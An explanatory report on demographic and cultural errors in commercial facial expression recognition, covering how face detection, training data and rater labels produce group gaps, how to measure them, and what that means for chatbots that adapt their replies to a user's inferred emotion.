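# Demographic and cultural error in commercial facial expression recognition, and its effect on chatbots that adapt to a user's inferred emotion

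## Emotion labels from faces and how their errors are counted

Facial expression recognition software assigns an emotion category or score to an image or video of a face. The Dutch company Noldus released an early commercial product, FaceReader, in 2007, and advertisers and psychologists have since used such software to see how people react to films, products and one another. Emotion-adaptive chatbots use it to label the user's face on camera, then adjust their replies to the label. Audits have found that some of the software makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, which raises the question of how many of those mistakes affect the chatbots' replies.

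Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot when the local branch closes on Saturday. She isn't upset, but her resting face has a low brow and a slightly downturned mouth, and the software labels it "angry". The chatbot apologises for the frustration, says it wants to put things right, and only gives the closing time in its third sentence. Noldus' *FaceReader methodology note* gives a similar example of a person whose most neutral image still scores 0.3 out of 1 for "angry". FaceReader has a calibration step to correct for such personal offsets.

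Several steps connect her face to her irritation. The camera takes an image. A classifier turns the image into an emotion label, usually the category with the highest score. A response policy, which is a written or learned rule for how to reply to each inferred emotion, turns the label into an instruction such as "be soothing". The chatbot writes the reply, and the user reacts to it. A wrong label does not always affect the reply. If the policy had ignored "angry" whenever the user's words were calm, the chatbot would have just told her the closing time. But the link between label and policy can also be very direct. Hume AI, a company that sells expression measurement, suggested in its *Expression Measurement API FAQ* that developers turn the scores into a sentence like "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated" and put it in a language model's prompt.

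Users may not correct these errors themselves, because they can't correct an adaptation they don't notice. In the user study for *Aura* (2026), a system that adapts a language model's reply to the user's inferred emotion while the reply is under way, no participant reported noticing any change mid-response. The study doesn't settle whether users would notice errors, since a badly mistaken adaptation is presumably easier to spot than an apt one.

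### What companies sell

Several large companies offer emotion as one of many attributes in a general face-analysis service. Amazon includes it in Rekognition and lists the categories on AWS's *Emotion* reference page. Google Cloud includes it in its Vision service. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceAttributes* can return an emotion type with a probability, Alibaba Cloud's *DetectImageFaces* returns an emotion with a confidence level, and Face++'s *Emotion Recognition* gives confidence scores for several emotions per face. Microsoft has retired emotion inference from its Face service.

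Specialist companies sell more detailed measurements. iMotions includes Affectiva's AFFDEX engine in its research software, and other firms can build the same technology into their own applications through iMotions' *Affectiva SDK*. MorphCast runs in the user's browser and produces 10 to 30 readings a second. In its terms of use, MorphCast (2026) lists "MorphCast for ChatGPT (EmotionGPT)" among its products. Hume AI closed its older service in June 2026. Its current one, the *Expression Measurement API*, accepts live video frame by frame, and the company advertises live scores on its product page, *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, as a way to guide an agent's next response.

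| Product | Categories | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Rekognition | happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear, unknown | confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Google Cloud Vision | joy, sorrow, anger, surprise | a word, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| FaceReader, from Noldus | happy, sad, angry, surprised, scared, disgusted, neutral | intensity from 0 to 1 for each, plus valence and arousal |
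| AFFDEX 2.0, from iMotions | joy, anger, fear, surprise, sadness, contempt, disgust, sentimentality, confusion | a score for each, plus valence and engagement |
| MorphCast | angry, disgust, fear, happy, neutral, sad, surprise | probabilities that sum to 1, plus valence and arousal |
| Hume AI | 48 expression names | probability from 0 to 1 for each |

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state looks, and arousal is how activated it looks. Scores from different products are less comparable than they appear. MorphCast's seven numbers always add up to 1, so a face that loses some "neutral" must gain some of another emotion. FaceReader's numbers need not add up to any fixed total, and a 0.3 for "angry" measures intensity. Google's service has no category for a calm face, so it rates all four emotions as unlikely and the developer has to decide how to handle that result.

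Valence can also be wrong when the label is right. FaceReader computes valence as the score for "happy" minus the highest score among the negative emotions. A person at rest who scores 0.6 for "neutral", 0.3 for "angry" and 0 for everything else gets the correct label, "neutral", but a valence of −0.3. A chatbot that responds to valence would treat this person as mildly displeased.

Most of the specialists, and Amazon, warn customers about the limits of their output. AWS states that its prediction is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and that customers should not use it as one. iMotions tells customers to interpret the output as expressed emotion, not felt emotion, and Hume AI gave much the same advice. Noldus says that FaceReader does not distinguish acted expressions from felt ones. MorphCast calls its outputs statistical estimates and has customers acknowledge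 that its results vary with culture, social context, lighting and individual habits of expression. The Face++ product page and Tencent's reference page carry no such warning.

A chatbot that tells a user "I'm sorry you're frustrated" treats an emotion label as a fact about the user's inner state. If the label came from Rekognition, the developer is using it in a way Amazon's documentation warns against. MorphCast's terms also prohibit customers from disclosing performance benchmark results, such as error rates, without the company's written consent.

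All of these are commercial classifiers, meaning that outside customers can buy them. Academic groups also publish classifiers, and general multimodal models will label the emotion in a face if prompted. These three kinds of system have different training data and outputs, so an error rate measured on one is at best weak evidence about the others.

### What counts as a correct label

Testers count a classifier's errors by comparing its outputs with reference labels, the emotions they treat as correct. They take each label from the emotion an actor was told to show, the judgement of people who look at the face, or what the person shown says they felt.

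Noldus tested FaceReader on posed pictures from the Amsterdam Dynamic Facial Expression Set, in which people trained to display particular emotions do so for the camera. Noldus reports that FaceReader labelled every "happy" image happy. That result applies to people who were trying to show an emotion clearly, unlike someone typing a question about closing times. iMotions acknowledges that camera-based systems, including its own, do better on posed or clearly expressed emotions than on subtle spontaneous ones.

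Human raters can label ordinary photographs. *Multi-Dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective*, a study of how people perceive expressions, had nine annotators rate each of 1,000 faces and found that observers could differ considerably over some expressions. If the tester uses the majority view, a face that splits the raters five to four gets the same label as one on which all nine agree, and the tester counts the software as wrong if it agrees with the four. On Hume AI's older service, a score reflected the likelihood that an average person would use a given emotion word for the expression.

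Only self-report concerns felt emotion, meaning what a person feels as distinct from what the face shows. Self-reports can be wrong, because people misremember and sometimes give the answer that sounds acceptable. Vendors can make strong accuracy claims without using self-report. Hume AI, for example, advertises leading agreement with expert ratings on a set of synthetic faces, which have no feelings to report. Simulations can also remove the difference between expression and feeling. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), a simulated student picks a recorded expression to fit its simulated state of mind, so the two match by design, whereas a real user's expression may not match what they feel.

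Whether the software is right to label the bank customer "angry" depends on what the label is checked against. It is wrong if a photographer had told her to look neutral, right if six out of nine raters think she looks angry, and wrong if she is asked and says she isn't angry. Suppose raters tend to see anger in the resting faces of a whole group of people, and the software has learned the same tendency. The software would look accurate for that group when measured against rater labels, and the audit would find no gap. So when an audit based on rater labels finds no gap, the software may treat the groups alike, or it may share the raters' bias.

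There is a case for using raters' labels as the reference for a chatbot. People respond to one another's visible expressions all the time, and a chatbot that did as well as an attentive stranger would be doing fairly well. But an attentive bank clerk who saw a cross-looking face and heard a calm question would answer the question. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates recognising a displayed expression from inferring the state behind it, and notes that work on the latter typically adds context and signals other than the face. An emotion-adaptive chatbot that relies on the label alone treats the displayed expression as the user's emotional state.

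### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 users and a single label, "angry". Suppose that 50 of them are angry according to the reference label. The software labels 40 of those 50 angry, along with 95 of the 950 who are not. (The numbers are made up, to show the arithmetic.)

| | Labelled angry | Not labelled angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

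Four measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all users whom the software gets right: (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%.
- The true positive rate is the share of angry users whom it labels angry: 40 / 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of users who are not angry whom it labels angry anyway: 95 / 950, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of "angry" labels that are true: 40 / 135, or about 30%.

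So a classifier with nearly 90% accuracy is wrong about seven times out of ten when it outputs "angry". This happens because few users are angry, and 10% of the 950 who aren't is more than 80% of the 50 who are. If half of the 1,000 users were angry, the same true and false positive rates would give 400 correct "angry" labels and 50 mistaken ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 89%. A vendor can't quote a positive predictive value that holds everywhere, because it depends on what share of users are angry. Accuracy can also mislead, since a program that never labelled anyone angry would be useless for detecting anger but would score 95% on the table above, higher than the classifier.

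If a chatbot soothes every user labelled angry, the positive predictive value is the share of its soothing replies that go to users who are actually angry. The false positive rate is the chance that a calm user gets one by mistake. A group gap exists when that chance differs between two groups of people, and overall accuracy is a poor way to detect it.

A hypothetical test has seven categories, with 100 pictures in each for group A and another 100 in each for group B. The software gets 90% of the expressive faces right in both groups. It labels 2 of group A's 100 neutral faces angry and 16 of group B's, and gets the other neutral faces right. Overall accuracy is 91.1% for A and 89.1% for B, a difference of only two percentage points, yet the software is eight times as likely to label a neutral face angry if it belongs to group B. If the software got 14 more of group B's 600 expressive faces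 right, overall accuracy would be identical for the two groups, but the gap on neutral faces would remain.

In that test, neutral faces make up one seventh of the pictures. They are probably far more common in chatbot use, making up most of the moments recorded, since people who ask about closing times, recipes or spreadsheet formulas are usually calm. If 900 moments out of 1,000 are neutral, the software would produce 18 false "angry" labels on neutral faces for group A and 144 for group B. Datasets of everyday photographs have a different mix. Georgiou and colleagues note that neutral and happy faces predominate in most public datasets, and there a classifier can get a high overall score by recognizing smiles, which doesn't measure how well it labels neutral faces. The figure to look for in an audit is the share of neutral faces labeled angry, sad or afraid, reported separately for each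 group.

### Race, skin tone, ethnicity and culture

Errors can be compared across groups defined by race, ethnicity, skin tone or culture. Race is a social category. People report their own or, in many face datasets, someone else assigns it by looking at the picture. Ethnicity refers to shared ancestry, language or heritage, and an ethnic group can include people of different races. Hispanic Americans, for example, may be of any race. Skin tone is the measured or rated lightness of the skin, which varies widely among people of the same race. Culture is learned and includes habits such as when to smile at a stranger and how much annoyance to show a clerk.

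Skin tone, facial features and culture can each cause errors in emotion labels in different ways, so they are not interchangeable. Skin tone can affect what the camera records, particularly in poor light. MorphCast, for instance, gives each frame a darkness score and by default skips frames that are too dark. The company describes the score as a check on lighting, but if darker skin also raised it, some users would get fewer labels, and an accuracy figure computed only from labelled frames would not reflect the missing ones. A classifier may also have learned to associate certain facial features with anger, which better lighting would not fix. If culture is the cause, people's faces move differently in the same situation, and even a perfectly exposed image would record the difference.

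Noldus acknowledges that expression differs between cultures, and its FaceReader software addresses this with separate face models, including one for "East-Asian faces". Customers choose a model according to the faces they plan to analyse, which treats appearance as a proxy for culture. But a man of Korean descent who grew up in Chicago and one who grew up in Seoul might both fit the East Asian model and still smile on different occasions. On a test set of 268 images of East Asian faces, that model reached 93% accuracy and the general model 91%. The difference is about five images, and either face shape or habits of expression could explain it.

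An audit that sorts people by race can show that a gap exists, but it can't by itself show whether the gap comes from skin tone or culture. To isolate skin tone, a researcher can lighten or darken the skin in a photograph without changing the expression. Isolating culture requires comparing people who look alike but grew up in different places.

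## How software turns a face into an emotion label, and where group differences enter

To turn an image into an emotion label, a classifier finds the face, crops and straightens it, extracts features, computes a score for each emotion and picks the highest. On video, it may also smooth the result over several frames. Differences between groups can arise at any of these steps. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared five commercial classifiers in *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*, but they could only submit images and record the results because companies keep their code private. The general design is publicly known, however, and researchers have tested some of the steps separately.

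### Finding the face

A face detector searches the image and draws a rectangle around each face. If it finds no face, the user gets no emotion label.

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with three academic ones. They damaged each of 66,662 images from four datasets in 15 ways, such as adding blur, noise or snow, at five levels of severity, which produced about five million images. They then measured how closely the boxes each detector drew around faces in the damaged images matched those it drew in the clean originals.

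All six detectors did worst on the oldest people. They also did worse on darker skin in the only dataset that recorded skin type, but those gaps were small, with odds ratios of about 1.0 to 1.1 (1 would mean no gap). The age gaps were much larger. In 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset, the detectors did worse on masculine-looking faces than on feminine-looking ones, which surprised the researchers because earlier reports on face recognition had found a bias against women. The gaps were about as large in the commercial detectors as in the academic ones.

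The detector's output on the clean image is the standard for comparison, so a face it misses there can't count against it later. The results therefore measure how easily a fault in the image disturbs a detector, and the groups could compare differently on the share of faces missed outright. This may help explain an unexpected result. Five of the six detectors were easier to disturb on dimly lit frames, but in dim light the gap between lighter and darker skin fell to zero, although one might expect poor light to cause more problems for people with dark skin. Perhaps the detectors had already missed the hardest faces in the clean frames, but Dooley and colleagues did not investigate causes.

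*Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018) measured missed faces directly by testing detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ on pictures of a computer-generated person. Every picture contained a face, so a detector that found none had missed one. The researchers varied the skin from light to dark, added wrinkles, turned the head, opened the mouth and closed the eyes. The missed faces tended to be darker than the detected ones and, to a lesser extent, more wrinkled. IBM's detector had the mildest skew, probably because the company had improved it after an earlier audit. The researchers used the same simulated person for every skin tone, so facial features that vary with ancestry can't explain the skew.

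It is harder to say how often this happens to real people. The simulated head could turn up to 145 degrees, where the camera mostly shows the back of it. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find pictures on which the detectors were likely to fail. Demographic differences were apparent in 1,000 pictures chosen this way, but not in 1,000 random ones. The skew may therefore be small in ordinary conditions or confined to difficult ones, and these results are for detectors from 2018.

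If the software misses a group's faces more often, that group loses whatever good the adaptation does, whereas if it mislabels them more often, the group gets adaptations that don't fit. When the detector misses the calm bank customer, the chatbot tells her when the branch closes, which is what she wanted. But a customer who is upset, say about a blocked card, loses out when the detector misses him, because he gets the standard reply while other upset customers get a gentler one. If the adaptation is mostly a nuisance, people whose faces are missed may even be slightly better off.

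Failures to detect faces can also hide a difference in labelling errors. Suppose the software finds every face in group A and labels 10% of the calm ones angry, but finds only 80% of the faces in group B and labels 12.5% of the calm ones it finds angry. Out of 1,000 calm people in each group, 100 get a false "angry" label. The false positive rates across all calm people are identical, yet the software is worse at both finding and labelling group B's faces. An audit needs to report detection and labelling separately to show this.

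### Cropping, alignment and poor images

Once the software has drawn a rectangle around the face, it typically crops the image to the face, rotates it until the eyes are level and scales it to a fixed size, so that later steps receive faces in roughly the same position. A badly placed rectangle can cut off the chin or the brow, and so can holding the phone at an odd angle. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the front cameras of 11 smartphone users captured the whole face only 29% of the time.

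For their own benchmark, they tested Amazon, Baidu, Face++, Microsoft and Affectiva on 838 posed photographs from three research collections. If the software failed to find a face, they recorded it as "missed" instead of "incorrect". On the clean photographs, the four products with a neutral category labelled between 96.6% and 100% of neutral faces correctly. The bank customer's problem therefore hardly arose, but these were posed faces. Anger was harder to recognise, and Face++ and Microsoft each identified only 48.4% of the angry faces.

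The researchers then tilted, shifted, darkened, brightened, blurred and added noise to the same photographs. Tilting the picture by 45 degrees hardly affected Amazon, Baidu or Face++, but Microsoft found only about 5% of the faces and Affectiva none. Moving the face down by a quarter, so that its lower part left the frame, cut Amazon's accuracy from 86.8% to 56.9%, even though Amazon still found every face. Strong blur cut Baidu's accuracy from 95.8% to 52.2%, though it also still found every face. The table shows the results of reducing the brightness by 75%. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

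| Product | Correct on clean images | Dark: face found | Dark: correct label | Dark: wrong label | Dark: correct among faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86.8% | 94.9% | 30.6% | 64.3% | 32% |
| Baidu | 95.8% | 69.2% | 36.5% | 32.7% | 53% |
| Face++ | 81.5% | 77.0% | 24.2% | 52.8% | 31% |
| Microsoft | 84.7% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 5.1% | 66% |
| Affectiva | 67.0% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 16.7% | 43% |

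(Affectiva had no neutral category, and its clean-image figure matches a count over the other six emotions alone.)

Amazon's accuracy in the dark was three times Microsoft's. But a chatbot using Amazon's labels would have received 64 wrong ones per 100 pictures, compared with five from Microsoft, which mostly returned no label. Microsoft's way of failing is much safer for a chatbot that replies normally when it has no label. Both companies have presumably changed their software since, and Microsoft no longer offers emotion labels in this service, but every vendor has to choose between guessing and returning no label.

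Yang and colleagues did not break their results down by group. Two of their three collections show Northern European, Mediterranean, "Caucasian" or Moroccan models, so the benchmark can't show whether dim light causes more errors for darker-skinned people. Darkening every pixel of a photograph also differs from photographing darker skin, because it darkens the background and the whites of the eyes too. But the benchmark does show that poor image quality alone can make an accurate classifier unreliable. If people in one group more often use cheap cameras or sit in badly lit rooms, they will get more errors even from software that is equally accurate for all groups in good light.

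### From features to a label

The software next converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called features. Older software often looked for action units, the individual muscle movements in a standard coding scheme, such as "brow lowered" or "lip corners raised". Most commercial products now use deep neural networks, which learn their own features from labelled photographs, and these need not correspond to muscle movements. Photographs also contain information about age, sex and ancestry, and a network will use any of it that helps predict the training labels. It may also mistake a lasting trait for a movement, for example by treating a wrinkle as a frown line. *Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI*, from the University of Jena, reports that sex, age and facial symmetry all skewed the predictions of research classifiers, in tests that included patients with facial palsy.

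From the features, the network computes a raw score for each emotion. Raw scores can be any number, so many classifiers convert them into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for emotion $i$, and the sum runs over all the emotions. Suppose a classifier has three categories and gives the bank customer's face these (invented) raw scores:

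| Emotion | Raw score $z$ | $e^z$ | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.57 |
| angry | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.35 |
| happy | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The classifier picks the label with the highest share, "neutral", which is correct. Suppose a facial feature unrelated to her expression, such as a heavy brow, adds 0.6 to the raw score for "angry". The shares become 0.45 for neutral, 0.49 for angry and 0.06 for happy, so the classifier labels her "angry".

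The same 0.6 shift would not change the label for a broad smile. If the raw score for "happy" were 5.0 and the other two scores were as in the table, the shift would lower the share for "happy" only from 0.93 to 0.91. A group-wide shift in the raw scores therefore changes the labels of faces whose top scores were already close, as they often are for resting faces.

Reporting only the highest-scoring label also discards the score, so a chatbot that receives "angry" can't tell whether the face scored 0.49 or 0.95. Not every product uses softmax, since FaceReader's intensities need not add up to 1. But any product that reports only its top category can turn a small difference in scores between groups into a different label.

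On video, the software may average the scores over recent frames or take a majority vote, so that the label doesn't flicker. This helps only with errors that come and go. Suppose the software mislabels 10% of frames in each of two groups. In group A the errors occur at random across everyone. In group B they all come from one person in ten, whose resting face is mislabeled in every frame. A majority vote over 15 frames would remove nearly all of group A's errors and none of group B's, so two groups with equal error rates per frame would have very different error rates in their final labels. Real frames a fraction of a second apart resemble one another, so smoothing would help group A less than this. Some methods of combining frames also raise the confidence score of a wrong label the longer it lasts.

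### Who is in the training data

The network's raw scores depend on the pictures it trained on. A group can make up too small a share of those pictures (under-representation), or it can appear often enough but mostly with certain labels (stereotyped pairing). For example, most of the faces labeled angry might be men's.

Under-representation is common in emotion datasets. Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021), in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, reviewed 130 of them, some audio only. Only 53 gave any information about participants' race or ethnicity. Among those that gave figures, 33 included White people, who made up 81% of participants on average, and only eight included Black people, who made up 9% on average. The datasets also had few children or people over 65, though most had about as many women as men.

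Skin tone follows a similar pattern. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate faces on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and applied it to widely used face datasets. None had a substantial share of tones 6 to 10, not even those built for fairness testing. The exact shares are uncertain because lighting can skew the model's ratings. These were within one step of the human rating for 87% of pictures in the model's own test set, but for only 70% in FACET, one of the audited datasets. The datasets are also general face collections, which researchers use for many purposes besides expression.

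Training data that stereotypically pairs one sex with particular emotions may do more damage than data that under-represents that sex, so adding more pictures of missing groups may not be enough, at least for sex. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, trained the same research network on many versions of AffectNet, a large set of labelled web photographs, changing only the mix of men and women. They then measured the true positive rate for each emotion and sex.

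One experiment varied the share of women in the whole training set from none to all, which had a fairly weak effect. The recognition rate for angry women changed most, by about 20% between the two extremes, and the other rates varied by up to 10%. Another experiment removed women only from the "happy" pictures and kept every other emotion half female. The network then recognised fewer than 40% of happy women, compared with over 85% when women made up more than a tenth of the happy faces.

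So a training set with no women did less harm to women than one that included them under every label except "happy". When the training set contains only men, the network can't use sex to predict the label and has to rely on the expression. But if women appear under every label except "happy", looking female becomes strong evidence that the label is not "happy".

Sex imbalance affected recognition of "angry" more than "happy". When men and women each supplied half of the angry faces, the network recognised about 40% of angry people of either sex. This rose to about 60% for a sex that supplied all the angry faces and fell to about 10% for a sex that supplied none. Even a moderate imbalance changed the rate for "angry", whereas the rate for "happy" dropped sharply only at the extremes.

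It is unclear whether this carries over to race. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues varied only sex, and they caution that their results may not hold for other characteristics. A network may also need more examples to handle unfamiliar skin tones than an unfamiliar sex. But race and emotion are still correlated in some datasets. Of the 20 expression datasets the researchers measured, they singled out ExpW, a set of web photographs, as one of the least biased, yet East Asian and Indian faces made up a much smaller share of its angry pictures than of the whole set. Laboratory datasets mostly avoid this problem because each participant poses every emotion, but they tend to include a narrower range of people.

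The image collections used to train general AI models also link sex with emotion. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, examined 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, a set of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators. They scored each pairing of a sex and an emotion with a measure called Z, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they overlap as much as the group sizes allow. Men and "anger" scored 0.42, and women and "happiness" 0.19. If men make up 60% of the faces, about what one of the researchers' models estimated, a Z of 0.42 means that about 77% of the faces labelled angry are men's. Links between emotion and race were weaker and depended on which model assigned the race.

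The result is partly circular because a research classifier supplied the emotion labels. If that classifier had learned to label men as angry too often, it would overcount angry men in any collection. The result is also more relevant to models trained on LAION-5B than to commercial classifiers, whose makers may never have used it.

### When the raters' bias becomes the standard

Software trained on equal numbers of faces from each group can still be biased if the people who labelled the faces were biased. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) tested for this by comparing how often human raters called men and women happy or angry when their faces made the same movements. They used the program OpenFace to detect these movements, known as action units. The table gives some of their results for three sets of web photographs.

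| Movement | Label | Dataset | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheeks and lip corners raised | happy | ExpW | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| cheeks and lip corners raised | happy | RAF-DB | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| cheeks and lip corners raised | happy | AffectNet | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| brow lowered | angry | ExpW | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| brow lowered | angry | RAF-DB | 29.5% | 6.1% |
| brow lowered | angry | AffectNet | 28.7% | 11.2% |

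Raters were more likely to call a smiling woman happy than a man with the same smile. In two of the datasets, they were far more likely to call a man with a lowered brow angry than a woman with a lowered brow. All the differences are statistically significant except the one for anger in ExpW.

The evidence is stronger for happiness, because Chen and Joo held both of the relevant movements fixed, and the gap remained when they used the strength of each movement instead of just its presence. For anger, they held only one movement fixed at a time. The men with lowered brows may also have had tighter lips or harder stares, so some of the difference in labels could reflect a real difference in expression. OpenFace was also less accurate at detecting lowered brows in men than in women, and they had to adjust its thresholds to even this out.

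Training passes such a difference on to the software. A network is usually trained to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the share it gives to the reference label. A network given only the brow position and the person's sex would minimise that penalty on the RAF-DB pictures by giving "angry" a share of 0.295 for men with lowered brows and 0.061 for women with lowered brows. In a classifier with two categories, "angry" and "not angry", the raw scores for these men and women would differ by about 1.9, three times the shift that changed the bank customer's label. A test whose labels had the same skew would not reveal the problem.

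To check that software picks this up, Chen and Joo trained a research network on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of each sex were smiling for the camera. The network labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. They then changed some of the training labels so that men and women with the same movements were equally often "happy", and trained the network again. The figures became 36.6% for women and 36.0% for men. Relabelling removed nearly all of the gap, so the labels must have caused most of it.

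Such a bias can also spread from one dataset to the next. People labelled only about half of AffectNet, and a network trained on their labels labelled the rest. The network labelled 37.4% of men with lowered brows "angry", compared with 11.8% of women with lowered brows, a wider gap than in the half that people labelled. If a company trained its own classifier on the network's labels, that classifier would learn the network's errors.

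Two laboratory datasets showed no significant differences between men and women. Chen and Joo attribute this to experts vetting the pictures. An equally important reason may be that a label in such a set usually starts from what the actor was told to show, which doesn't depend on a rater's impression. The laboratory sets are also small, with 980 and 1,207 pictures, so a statistical test could miss a gap of several percentage points.

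The raters' own backgrounds might matter too, since there is some evidence that people read emotions more accurately in members of their own ethnic group. This is hard to check because only 13 of the 130 datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed included any information about the raters' race or ethnicity, and only one of those 13 had Black raters.

Chen and Joo found that raters generally labeled younger people happy more readily. Among ExpW faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, raters labeled 71.6% of those under 40 "happy", compared with 60.6% of those aged 40 or over. Chen and Joo found no systematic bias by race, but White people dominated most of the datasets, and the racial comparison covered only the label "happy". It didn't test whether raters see anger more readily in the faces of some racial groups, which matters more for a chatbot that soothes people it labels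 angry.

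## Measured differences by race and skin tone

The best-known evidence on race and negative emotion labels is Rhue's (2018) audit of commercial classifiers, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*. Rhue submitted photographs of professional basketball players to Face++ and Microsoft, and both services gave Black players more negative scores than White players.

### Players with similar smiles

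Lauren Rhue, who studies information systems at the University of Maryland, compared the emotion scores that Face++ and Microsoft's software gave to 400 portraits of NBA players from the 2016–17 season. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft scored them as three times as contemptuous. Rhue wrote in The Conversation that the players are similar in age, sex, athleticism and clothing, and that they all look at the camera. These similarities rule out several other explanations for the differences in scores.

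Those ratios cover all the photographs and don't account for how much each player smiled. Rhue also compared Black and White players with similar smiles, using coarsened exact matching, which sorts cases into bands and compares only those in the same band. The average scores were much closer in this comparison, though noticeable differences remained. So "twice as angry" probably overstates the gap between two players who are smiling equally.

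Face++ scored Black players as angrier at every degree of smiling. Microsoft scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A fixed shift in the raw scores would produce the Microsoft pattern because it would barely change the result for a broad smile. Face++ may have had a larger shift, or its anger score may have depended less on the mouth.

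The differences could be large even between players with similar smile scores. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White, smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but it rated Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry. If the percentages for all the emotions add up to 100, no other emotion can have scored above 33.8% for Collison, so his top label would still have been "happy". The difference would therefore have affected a chatbot only if it received the scores as well as the label, in which case it would have had reason to treat Collison as somewhat annoyed.

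This comparison has no reference labels, so it can't show which scores were wrong or whether either service was less accurate for Black players. Some players may really have been annoyed at being photographed. Rhue found that the services scored similar smiles unequally. That is still a problem for a chatbot, because two users who look equally pleasant should get similar replies unless they differ in some other way.

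Matching players by smile score also has a weakness, at least when the scores come from the software being audited, as they do for Collison and Hayward. If Face++ overrates Black players' smiles, matching pairs them with White players who are smiling more, and part of the anger gap reflects a true difference in expression. If Face++ underrates their smiles, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Matching on smiles also doesn't account for the brows, which can differ between players whose mouths look identical. All 400 photographs show male professional athletes, so the ratios may not hold for women or older people.

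### Posed faces with a known answer

In *Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services*, Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2020) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on photographs with reference labels. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, in which people in identical grey T-shirts pose set expressions against a white background. They compared results for 990 pictures of Black and White people with angry, happy, fearful or neutral faces. The table shows the average anger scores where they found a significant difference by race.

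| Service | Faces | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (0 to 100) | men posing anger | 57.7 | 39.1 |
| Amazon (0 to 100) | women posing happiness | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Microsoft (0 to 1) | men posing anger | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Kyriakou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the software perpetuates the stereotype of the angry Black man, but the men in the first and third rows were posing anger, so a high anger score is correct. On these pictures, Amazon and Microsoft did better on Black men and tended to miss anger in White men. A chatbot that soothed people with high anger scores would therefore miss angry White men more often than angry Black men. This gap is a different error from labelling calm Black men angry. The gap for happy women does go in the harmful direction, but at 1.4 points out of 100 it is far too small to change a label unless two emotions were almost tied.

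The researchers found no significant difference by race on neutral faces in any of the three services. Neutral faces matter most for a chatbot whose users are mostly calm. The sample of neutral pictures, 104 of Black men and 90 of White men, was big enough to reveal a large gap but perhaps not a small one. For Google, the researchers found no significant difference by race on any expression.

A system that treats groups equally on neutral faces can still misread those faces. Kyriakou and colleagues published Amazon's scores for four neutral faces. The highest score was "disgusted" for a Black woman, "sad" for a White woman, "angry" for a White man and "calm" only for a Black man. The White man scored 63 for "angry" and 18 for "calm". In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, Amazon labelled nearly all neutral faces correctly. Kyriakou and colleagues may have chosen their four examples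 because they showed errors.

It is unclear whether these results conflict with Rhue's. She found Microsoft's gap in contempt scores, while Kyriakou and colleagues mainly compared anger, happiness and sadness. A player's half-smile is also more ambiguous than a deliberately blank face. If Microsoft's software made errors mainly on ambiguous faces, a database of clear poses would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

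Rhue suggested that the software reflects people's biases. To check this, Kyriakou and colleagues had online workers in the United States and India label the angry, happy and fearful faces, and the workers showed no tendency to see more anger in Black faces. This is only weak evidence against Rhue's explanation. The researchers acknowledge that accepting only workers who met a 70% accuracy requirement could have screened out the more biased ones. The workers also never saw the neutral faces, where a bias would have been most likely to show.

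### The age of the commercial results

Rhue later extended her audit to Amazon Rekognition. The Star's *US professor wants to expose the hidden bias in AI* (2022) reported that she had examined it along with Face++ and Microsoft and found what she called "really stark" racial disparities. In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, which is mainly about whether people correct biased scores, Rhue (2024) ran three commercial products, presumably the same ones, on two sets of face images and found their scores highly inconsistent with one another. If two products disagree about the same face, a gap measured in one doesn't reliably predict the gap in the other, and a developer who switches supplier may change which users get the wrong replies.

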